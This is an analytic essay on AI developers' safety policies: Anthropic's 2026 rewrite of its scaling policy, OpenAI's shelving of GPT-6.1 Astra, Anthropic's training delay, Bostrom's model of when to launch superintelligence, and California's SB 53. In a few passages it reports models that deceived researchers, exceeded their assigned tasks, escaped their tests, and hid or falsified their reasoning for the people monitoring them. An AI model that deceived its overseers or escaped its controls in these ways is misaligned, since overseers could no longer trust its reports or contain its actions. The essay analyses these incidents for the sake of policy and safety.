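Developers could meanwhile use the remedy from the road-salting experiment and state a probability. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the company's higher biological threshold, which could mean a 2% chance of error or a 30% chance. Stating a number would also be fairer to a developer that has good reasons for its alarms even though most turn out to be false. A developer that puts the danger at 30% on five separate occasions has a 17% chance of raising five false alarms, even if its estimates are perfect.

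But the students in the experiment could see how the forecasts turned out, night after night. Five AI alarms are too few to tell a careful forecaster from one that exaggerates. If the true chance were 3% each time, the probability that all five alarms would be false is 86%. Five false alarms would favor exaggeration by about five to one, which is suggestive but far from proof. In practice, people would also argue about whether each alarm was false.

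Low probabilities can also discourage people from taking worthwhile precautions. In the earlier road-salting experiment, students who saw probabilities salted less than other students on nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, when salting was just worthwhile. For AI, a chance of 1% or 2% can justify a restriction, but many people will take "2%" as a reason to do nothing. A developer should therefore publish the recommended action along with the probability. Students made their best decisions when they had both, and explaining the arithmetic behind the advice helped little.

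## Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite and the cost of stopping while rivals continue

The release rule assumes that a developer prevents harm by holding back a dangerous model. But much of the harm may happen anyway if users switch to an equally dangerous model from a rival, and there may be more of it if the rival is less careful. Anthropic gave this problem, called competitive displacement, as the main reason for its February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's triggers and safeguards. Since 2023 the company had appeared to promise that it would stop if its safeguards weren't ready. It now promises to stop only in a few situations, all of which depend on its competitors.

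### What Anthropic promised from 2023

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing training or delaying release whenever its protections were inadequate for its models' capabilities. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI.

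The commitment always had an exception. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's triggers, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

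Anthropic also changed the requirements themselves. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but a company facing a delay has a strong incentive to accept it.

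### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. More demanding measures, such as security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

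To make up for this, Anthropic promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve.

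The remaining commitments to delay, in an appendix on competitors, apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if its protections are worse than those of competitors with such models and it has strong evidence that all of those competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

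This leaves out the most likely situation, in which several rivals are close behind and some are more careful than others. The appendix also leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is uncertain about its rivals, whereas uncertainty about Opus 4 led it to add safeguards. Suppose that Anthropic has four competitors, each with an independent 10% chance of being close to a highly capable model. The chance that none of them is close is only 66%, too low to be clear evidence of a lead. To be 95% sure that none is close, Anthropic would have to put the chance for each competitor at about 1.3%, and it can't see inside their laboratories.

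Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. The amendments did not restore the old commitment, so Anthropic is still rarely obliged to pause. They did add that it can pause in other circumstances, as it always could, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

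### The displacement argument

The argument for dropping the commitment has four steps:

1. A developer that pauses loses its position.
2. Its rivals take its place.
3. Those rivals are less careful.
4. The total risk from AI therefore rises.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the other steps without some numbers. Suppose people using one developer's models cause 100 units of expected harm a year. If the developer stops, some of its users move to a rival and the rest do without. The table shows how much expected harm these people then cause, depending on how many of them move and how much riskier the rival's model is per user.

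| Share of users who move | Rival equally risky | Rival twice as risky | Rival five times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| 90% | 90 | 180 | 450 |

Stopping raises total risk only if the share of users who move to the rival, multiplied by the rival's relative risk, is more than 1. If half the users move, the rival has to be more than twice as risky. If the rival is equally risky, users moving to it can't raise total risk, but stopping reduces that risk very little when nearly everyone moves.

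Anthropic emphasizes the loss of its influence more than the movement of its users to rivals. It argues that if it stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This loss of influence could matter more than where the users go. Suppose Anthropic's models do 100 units of harm a year and other developers' models do 900. If half of Anthropic's users move to equally risky rivals, stopping prevents 50 units. But if the loss of Anthropic's influence also makes other developers' models 5.6% more harmful, the whole gain disappears.

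Anthropic has clearly had some influence, since 11 other companies adopted similar policies. But the policy they followed included an apparent promise to pause, so some of that influence may have come from the commitment Anthropic has now dropped.

### How well the argument holds up

Whether a developer loses its lead by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the developer is. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and when Fable 5 came out nine weeks later, at least one close observer still thought it was obviously the best model. Anthropic kept developing its models in the meantime, so this is evidence about withholding a model, not about stopping work.

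Anthropic was worried about a much longer pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would reach triggers within two years that call for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview only about seven months ahead of the trend, so a pause of years would have used up Anthropic's lead.

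There is less evidence about how many users would switch to a rival. A developer that withholds a new model can usually keep selling the old one, so it wouldn't necessarily lose all its users. The US export controls of June 2026 created something close to an experiment by forcing Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all users from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic should be able to count from its records how many of them turned to its older models, how many stopped using its products, and how many came back. But these counts would understate the losses from a long suspension, since this one lasted less than three weeks.

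The claim that rivals are less careful is doubtful for the largest of them. OpenAI placed its Astra model at the highest level of its scale, slowed some training and strengthened its safeguards before release. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke out of their tests in 2026. Four of the seven known breaches were Anthropic's, but Anthropic also published the most thorough search for them, so the count can't be used to rank the companies. The claim is more plausible for developers of open-weight models, because anyone can remove a published model's safeguards.

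The relative risk in the table is therefore an average over the models that departing users switch to. If 90% of them choose an equally risky rival and 10% choose one that is ten times as risky, the average is 1.9. With that average, stopping raises total harm if more than about 53% of users switch. People who want to do harm are probably more likely than other customers to choose the least protected model. But many of them may already be using such models, in which case a pause by Anthropic would not change what they do.

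The argument also depends on the assumption that Anthropic would be the careful developer. Under the old policy, it would have paused only because its own safeguards weren't ready. If it released the model anyway, it would also be giving users an underprotected model, which might be no safer than a rival's. The right comparison is between the rival's model and the one Anthropic is about to release, regardless of Anthropic's record on earlier models.

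Anthropic presents displacement as a forecast. In February it wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in July. The forecast is plausible for a pause of several years with careless rivals close behind, but much less convincing for a delay of a few weeks to finish a safeguard. The rewrite removed the general obligation to delay in both cases.

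### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

Karnofsky also gives reasons that don't depend on rivals being careless. One is that a developer should seek the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". Measures that are very burdensome but only modestly useful take up safety staff's time, tempt employees to follow the letter of a rule but not its spirit, and turn others against safety policies in general.

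This differs from the release rule, under which a company should take any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose a company is willing to bear 10 units of business cost. A pause would use all 10 and prevent 20 units of harm. Five smaller measures would cost 2 units each and prevent 8 units of harm each, or 40 in total. The pause passes the release rule, but the smaller measures would prevent twice as much harm for the same cost.

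The weakness in this reasoning is the limit of 10. With a limit of 20, the company could pause and take the smaller measures as well, which would prevent 60 units if their effects add up. The company chooses the limit, although most of the harm would fall on other people. Karnofsky argues that balancing safety against business needs is better for safety in the end, because companies that ignored those needs would provoke a backlash. That may well be true, but it doesn't determine how high the limit should be.

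Karnofsky believes the old policy led Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak in the areas it cared about most, because the goal was public and required many departments to cooperate. But the policy also led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its models, and he worries that the company neglected less glamorous kinds of security as a result. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

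There is a little evidence that the new, nonbinding goals can work. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose this goal partly because it seemed achievable. A better test will come when Anthropic can meet a goal only by delaying a profitable model.

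Karnofsky's other objection is that most people would probably see a company that paused alone as alarmist, because he expects developers to spend a long time in the position Anthropic was in with Opus 4, unable to show convincingly that their models are either safe or dangerous.

He thinks pausing alone could someday be the best way to sound the alarm, depending on the evidence and the politics of the time, but that nobody can specify the right circumstances in advance. He also argues that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everyone stop, so a company that falls behind may find it harder to persuade the others.

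Karnofsky has a personal stake in the question. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He was already promoting these policies then, so the interest alone doesn't explain why he later wanted a looser one. It is still a reason to have people with nothing to gain check the argument, particularly the estimate of how much a pause would achieve.

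### The incentive not to find danger

Under the old policy, Anthropic's staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher triggers could force the company to stop. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he felt the pressure himself.

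A severe penalty can therefore cause misses. In the original example, a test caught 40 of 50 dangerous models. Suppose staff who dread a pause explain away a quarter of those 40 alarms. The company then acts on only 30, and its misses double from 10 to 20. If it drops the penalty, the staff may report all 40, but the company will respond with something milder than a pause.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the milder response prevents. If a pause would prevent all the harm from a dangerous model, the milder response has to prevent at least 75% of it to do as well overall. If displacement means a pause would prevent only half the harm, that threshold falls to 37.5%. A Risk Report by itself probably falls well short of either figure, because describing a danger doesn't stop anyone from exploiting it. Strong filters on the same model might prevent much more.

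Anthropic's trigger for AI research shows how hard these judgments had become. Under the old policy, a model crossed the trigger if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 raised the trigger much higher, to the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. A skeptic could say that Anthropic moved the trigger just as its models were about to reach it. But the company had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its newest models whether or not they crossed the trigger, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

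Anthropic has since revised the new trigger twice. In the July version, a model meets the trigger if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The trigger is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. If AI systems normally improve ninefold a year by some measure, doubling the speed means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

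The July version also covers a case in which progress would have slowed to a third of its old rate without AI, but AI researchers brought it back to that rate. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the trigger, because it wants the trigger to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and the overall pace would be steady. But the company would by then depend on AI for most of its progress, and the pace could triple if whatever had slowed the work went away.

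Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic still has an incentive to avoid unwelcome findings. If a model crosses this trigger, Anthropic may still have to delay if it has a clear lead, and to get an outside review if it has significantly redacted its Risk Report. Williams and Freund object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside body that lost nothing from a pause could make the same findings under much less pressure.

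### Was the promise binding?

The most common complaint about the rewrite is that Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz collected much of the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic said the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

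Anthropic's defenders can point to the exception for competitors and to the company's right to revise the policy. Hubinger says he was describing what the limits were, not promising that they would never change. But Karnofsky agrees that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that. Drake Thomas, another employee, admits that he and others presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were.

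The text was always conditional, but Anthropic let people believe otherwise and benefited from it. Critics contend that the apparent promise helped it recruit people worried about AI and argue for voluntary policies when governments might have passed stricter rules. Mowshowitz thinks the broken promise will make it harder for others to trust Anthropic, and for AI companies to cooperate with one another and with governments. If rivals don't believe a company will keep a promise to stop, they have no reason to stop in return.

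Mowshowitz still preferred that Anthropic admit the change instead of waiting until a trigger forced it to. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to a similar view. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they put less value on the lost commitment and more on the new reports.

Mowshowitz also quotes a different worry from Chris Painter of METR, that without definite triggers, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Painter compared this to boiling a frog. A Risk Report every few months could reveal such a trend, but only if someone decides in advance how much of an increase is too much.

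### A pause as a signal

Critics also dispute that a lone pause would achieve nothing. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

The lost revenue would make a pause convincing. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company sincerely believes its model is dangerous. A sincere company has a 50% chance of pausing for six months, and one that only wants attention has a 5% chance, because six months of lost sales is a high price for publicity. If the company pauses, the legislator should raise the estimate to about 53%. A worrying report costs much less, so an insincere company might have a 25% chance of publishing one. If a sincere company is again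 50% likely to publish, the report should raise the estimate only to 18%.

But a pause can convince people that a company is sincere without showing that it is right. Karnofsky worries that outsiders would accept Anthropic's sincerity and still think it deluded. A pause would therefore work best alongside evidence that others can check. It would also help if the company said what would end the pause, since rivals could then judge whether it was responding to a specific problem or a general fear.

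Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at serious sacrifice to itself. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is too early to say whether the pause will be long enough, or the sacrifice serious enough, to meet Mowshowitz's condition.

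### How other companies' policies treat rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework for cases where another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It says they will protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection, and that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

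| Policy | Starting point | When the company may do less |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | In an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | If a rival passes a trigger, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have safeguards ready before release | If a rival has a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI meets several conditions |
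| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Measures recommended for the whole industry | If others don't adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Keep existing protections and pursue public goals | It needs no exception, because it must delay only if it has a clear lead or all its rivals are demonstrably safe |

OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival has such a system, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply before a rival had crossed a trigger and did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the rival.

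These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to use a rival as an excuse, but they may still allow it to weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of harmful requests and a careless rival's block 50%. If OpenAI lowered its figure to 51%, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the share of harmful requests getting through would rise almost tenfold, from 5% to 49%. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

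If four developers had the same clause, one careless rival could also let all four lower their safeguards to just above its level. Each might correctly judge that its own change added little risk, since attackers could already use the rival's model. But together they would make weak safeguards normal, and a fifth developer could then cite all of them. Mowshowitz fears that pointing to a worse competitor will become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reports. A developer could limit this effect by setting a minimum level of protection that it will keep whatever its rivals do, as Anthropic has done for chemical and biological weapons.

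## GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's training delay and the price of holding back

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of a model and Anthropic postponed the training of one. Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same. If caution is expensive for a developer, these decisions should have had some detectable effect on revenue, customers or share prices.

### The model OpenAI shelved

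On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standard, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model didn't follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. So the alarm was about the model's behaviour, not a dangerous ability such as helping to make weapons.

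Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quoted researchers who mostly approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared releasing such a model to selling a car with brakes that sometimes fail, but added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI's tests found misbehavior, but not whether releasing the model would have been a serious miss.

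Fazl Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the underlying cause. That warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, at most two months after customers would have had the canceled model. The delay was probably worthwhile if OpenAI fixed the cause in that time, but it did little for users if OpenAI only produced a model that passes the tests.

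### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's measures on 30 November in an essay that also called for new laws (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. No safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

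Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco reported. The essay's other measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, which then do the same.

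Unlike the other precautions in these cases, the training delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so nobody could have tested it. The delay would be a false alarm if the model would have been just as safe without the extra six weeks of work, but nobody will ever be able to check that.

### The missing evidence of commercial losses

There are no public figures for the revenue, users or business customers that either company lost through these decisions, but there is reason to expect small losses so far. OpenAI's customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old when the company shelved its successor. Anthropic's training delay doesn't affect the models it already sells, as Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

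Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so OpenAI may have lost a few weeks of having the newest leading model. Nobody has shown that customers switched as a result. Any similar loss from Anthropic's training delay would appear in 2027, when the postponed model would have gone on sale.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it. That would weaken Anthropic's competitive position, but it may or may not reduce sales.

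One piece of evidence from the stock market points the other way. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. A week earlier they had dipped below their IPO price of $83. These figures imply a previous close of about $91.50, so the shares had already recovered at least 10% before the news. The stock is so volatile that one morning's rise is weak evidence about the delay. Investors may also have liked Amodei's proposed laws, which would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

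In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relayed a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down the company's public warnings. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

The clearest known loss is in staff time. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models' capabilities to safety work, including alignment. Their old projects will presumably progress more slowly, though this is partly the intention for a company that wants to slow down.

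It is also unclear how much difference the training delay made. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would now use its computers for later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the delay were only a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic could answer the first reader's question by publishing what it had scheduled for those computers and how it is using them instead.

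Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice. Caution appears to have done little commercial harm to either company so far, but harm that takes a year to appear would not be visible yet.

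### Why six weeks may postpone danger by only a few days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Only about 5% to 7% of the delay would therefore last, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

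The figure is so low because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not stopping its research. Staff can keep improving their training methods, and the run that starts in January can use the improvements. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers. If the model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), six weeks without it would set research back by about two and a half days.

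The 14-day wait should do more, because Anthropic would repeat it with every new frontier model. The table shows the estimated delay to three milestones if developers keep repeating such a wait while AI takes over more of AI research. The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same forecasting model. Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait.

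| Wait after each new model | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

During each wait, researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Each wait therefore sets them back by much less than 14 days, but the setbacks add up over many models. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and nobody has yet seen the process they describe. We can also infer little from them about the whole field if only Anthropic waits, since a rival could reach each milestone first.

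Amodei has written that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the danger. A 60-day wait would provide about a sixth of a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new measures to slowing down to 85.

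### Slowing the field and fixing one model

These criticisms judge the delay by how much it slows AI progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level arrive in a country or the world. By that standard, a delay of two or three days makes almost no difference.

But Amodei's main stated reason was to improve the security and alignment of one model, and the staff get the full six weeks for that work. Suppose they cut the chance that someone steals the model from 3% to 2%, and a theft would do $10 billion of expected harm. The delay is then worth $100 million, even if the rest of the field doesn't slow down.

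Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was entirely of this second kind. It did not keep more capable models off the market for long, since OpenAI released one in November. Its value depends on whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better behaved than GPT-6.1 Astra would have been, and on how much harm the earlier model would have done in the meantime.

A waiting period can serve both purposes if the developer spends it testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring developers from using any new version of a frontier model internally, except for safety tests, until a fixed number of days after they register it with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Developers could keep training the model during the wait, partly because if training paused, better methods would pile up and take effect all at once when it resumed.

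Anthropic's wait is narrower because it blocks only research on making future models more capable. Two weeks may also be too short to find the worst problems. Some appear only when a model works on long tasks or in large groups of agents. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the Opus 4.6 breach.

### The benefits forgone

Delay may harm not only the developer but also people who would have benefited from better AI, and this is probably the best argument that caution hurts everyone. Amodei takes this argument seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, but he still argues for slowing down.

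The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the argument in most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might be able to cure disease and reverse aging.

His simplest model offers a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 more years to live. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

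(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. In terms of the release rule, each person loses 40 years of life from a miss and 1,360 from a false alarm, which makes the false alarm 34 times as bad. The conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. Safety research gradually lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people keep dying in the meantime, at about 2.5% a year. Waiting is worthwhile only while each year of research lowers the risk by more than people lose by dying first. Applying his life expectancies to a starting risk of 20% gives these results:

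| Share of the remaining risk that a year of safety research removes | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| 5% | Now |
| 10% | After about 8 months |
| 20% | After about 3.2 years |
| 50% | After about 2.6 years |
| 90% | After about 1.3 years |

Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and people don't need to wait long if it is very fast. Bostrom also tries discounting, which means giving less weight to years of life further in the future. This generally favors longer delays because it shrinks the value of living for centuries. But if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, discounting can favor an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

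The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is easy to misuse in arguments about short delays, such as the weeks by which OpenAI and Anthropic postponed their models. On Bostrom's numbers, the average person has about a 0.3% chance of dying during a six-week delay. If six weeks of work would remove the danger completely, that person should prefer to wait whenever the risk of catastrophe is above about 0.3%. Shorter delays also lose fewer benefits. If Anthropic's training delay postpones powerful AI by only two or three days, it postpones any cures by about as long.

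Bostrom favors short delays in many cases. He advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety work may be most useful, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. What OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to this advice than postponing a training run is.

A short pause could still be very harmful if it turned into a long one. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) raises the concern that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive after a general pause. The rise in Anthropic's shares is slight evidence against this, but one company's six-week delay is a poor test of what would happen if the whole industry stopped.

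### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only people alive now. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out everyone who would live later if humanity survives. Bostrom openly says he has set those people aside, and in the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on a forum, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. His defenders add that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

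Including those people lowers the highest acceptable risk in the simple model from 97% to about 1%. This assumes that 10 billion people would be alive at any time over the next 100,000 years, with or without superintelligence, unless it killed everyone.

That calculation assumes that humanity is otherwise safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that superintelligence could also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. If superintelligence would remove a 10% chance of extinction from other causes, the acceptable risk in the example rises to about 11%. Delay therefore tends to lower total risk only if AI is more dangerous than the other threats combined.

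Häggström also objects that most people would be appalled by a gamble with a high chance of killing everyone, even if it offered them a thousand years of life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A defender of Bostrom could answer that people who will die during a delay haven't agreed to that either, but this is a better argument for asking them than for letting a few companies choose.

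### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also keep using a model without releasing it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some people want the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others want them to stop training new ones.

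Part of the worry is that tests will miss more dangers as models improve. Mills' sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. These accounts are anonymous, and some of the insiders think the problem is fixable.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Customers can't misuse a model that is kept internal, but someone could still steal it, and it could still escape from a test, as OpenAI's research model did before the attack on Hugging Face.

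It also changes who bears the loss from a false alarm. Suppose a safe model would earn its developer $20 million a month and give users $80 million of benefits beyond what they pay. If the developer withholds the model and gains $25 million a month from faster research, it ends up $5 million a month better off while users lose $80 million. Withholding the model would then not show that the developer had sacrificed anything. The public could still benefit, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the company would decide which problems the model worked on and who saw the results.

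## California's SB 53, Anthropic's draft federal bill and who pays for errors

A company can benefit from withholding a safe model while its users are worse off, and releasing a dangerous model may harm people who never used it. Laws can correct this by deciding who judges a model, who has to prove what, and who pays for a wrong judgment. So far, they have mostly let developers judge their own models.

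### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

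Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The framework has to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so each company chooses its own. A company could comply with a framework that restricts a model only once the company is 95% sure of the danger. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

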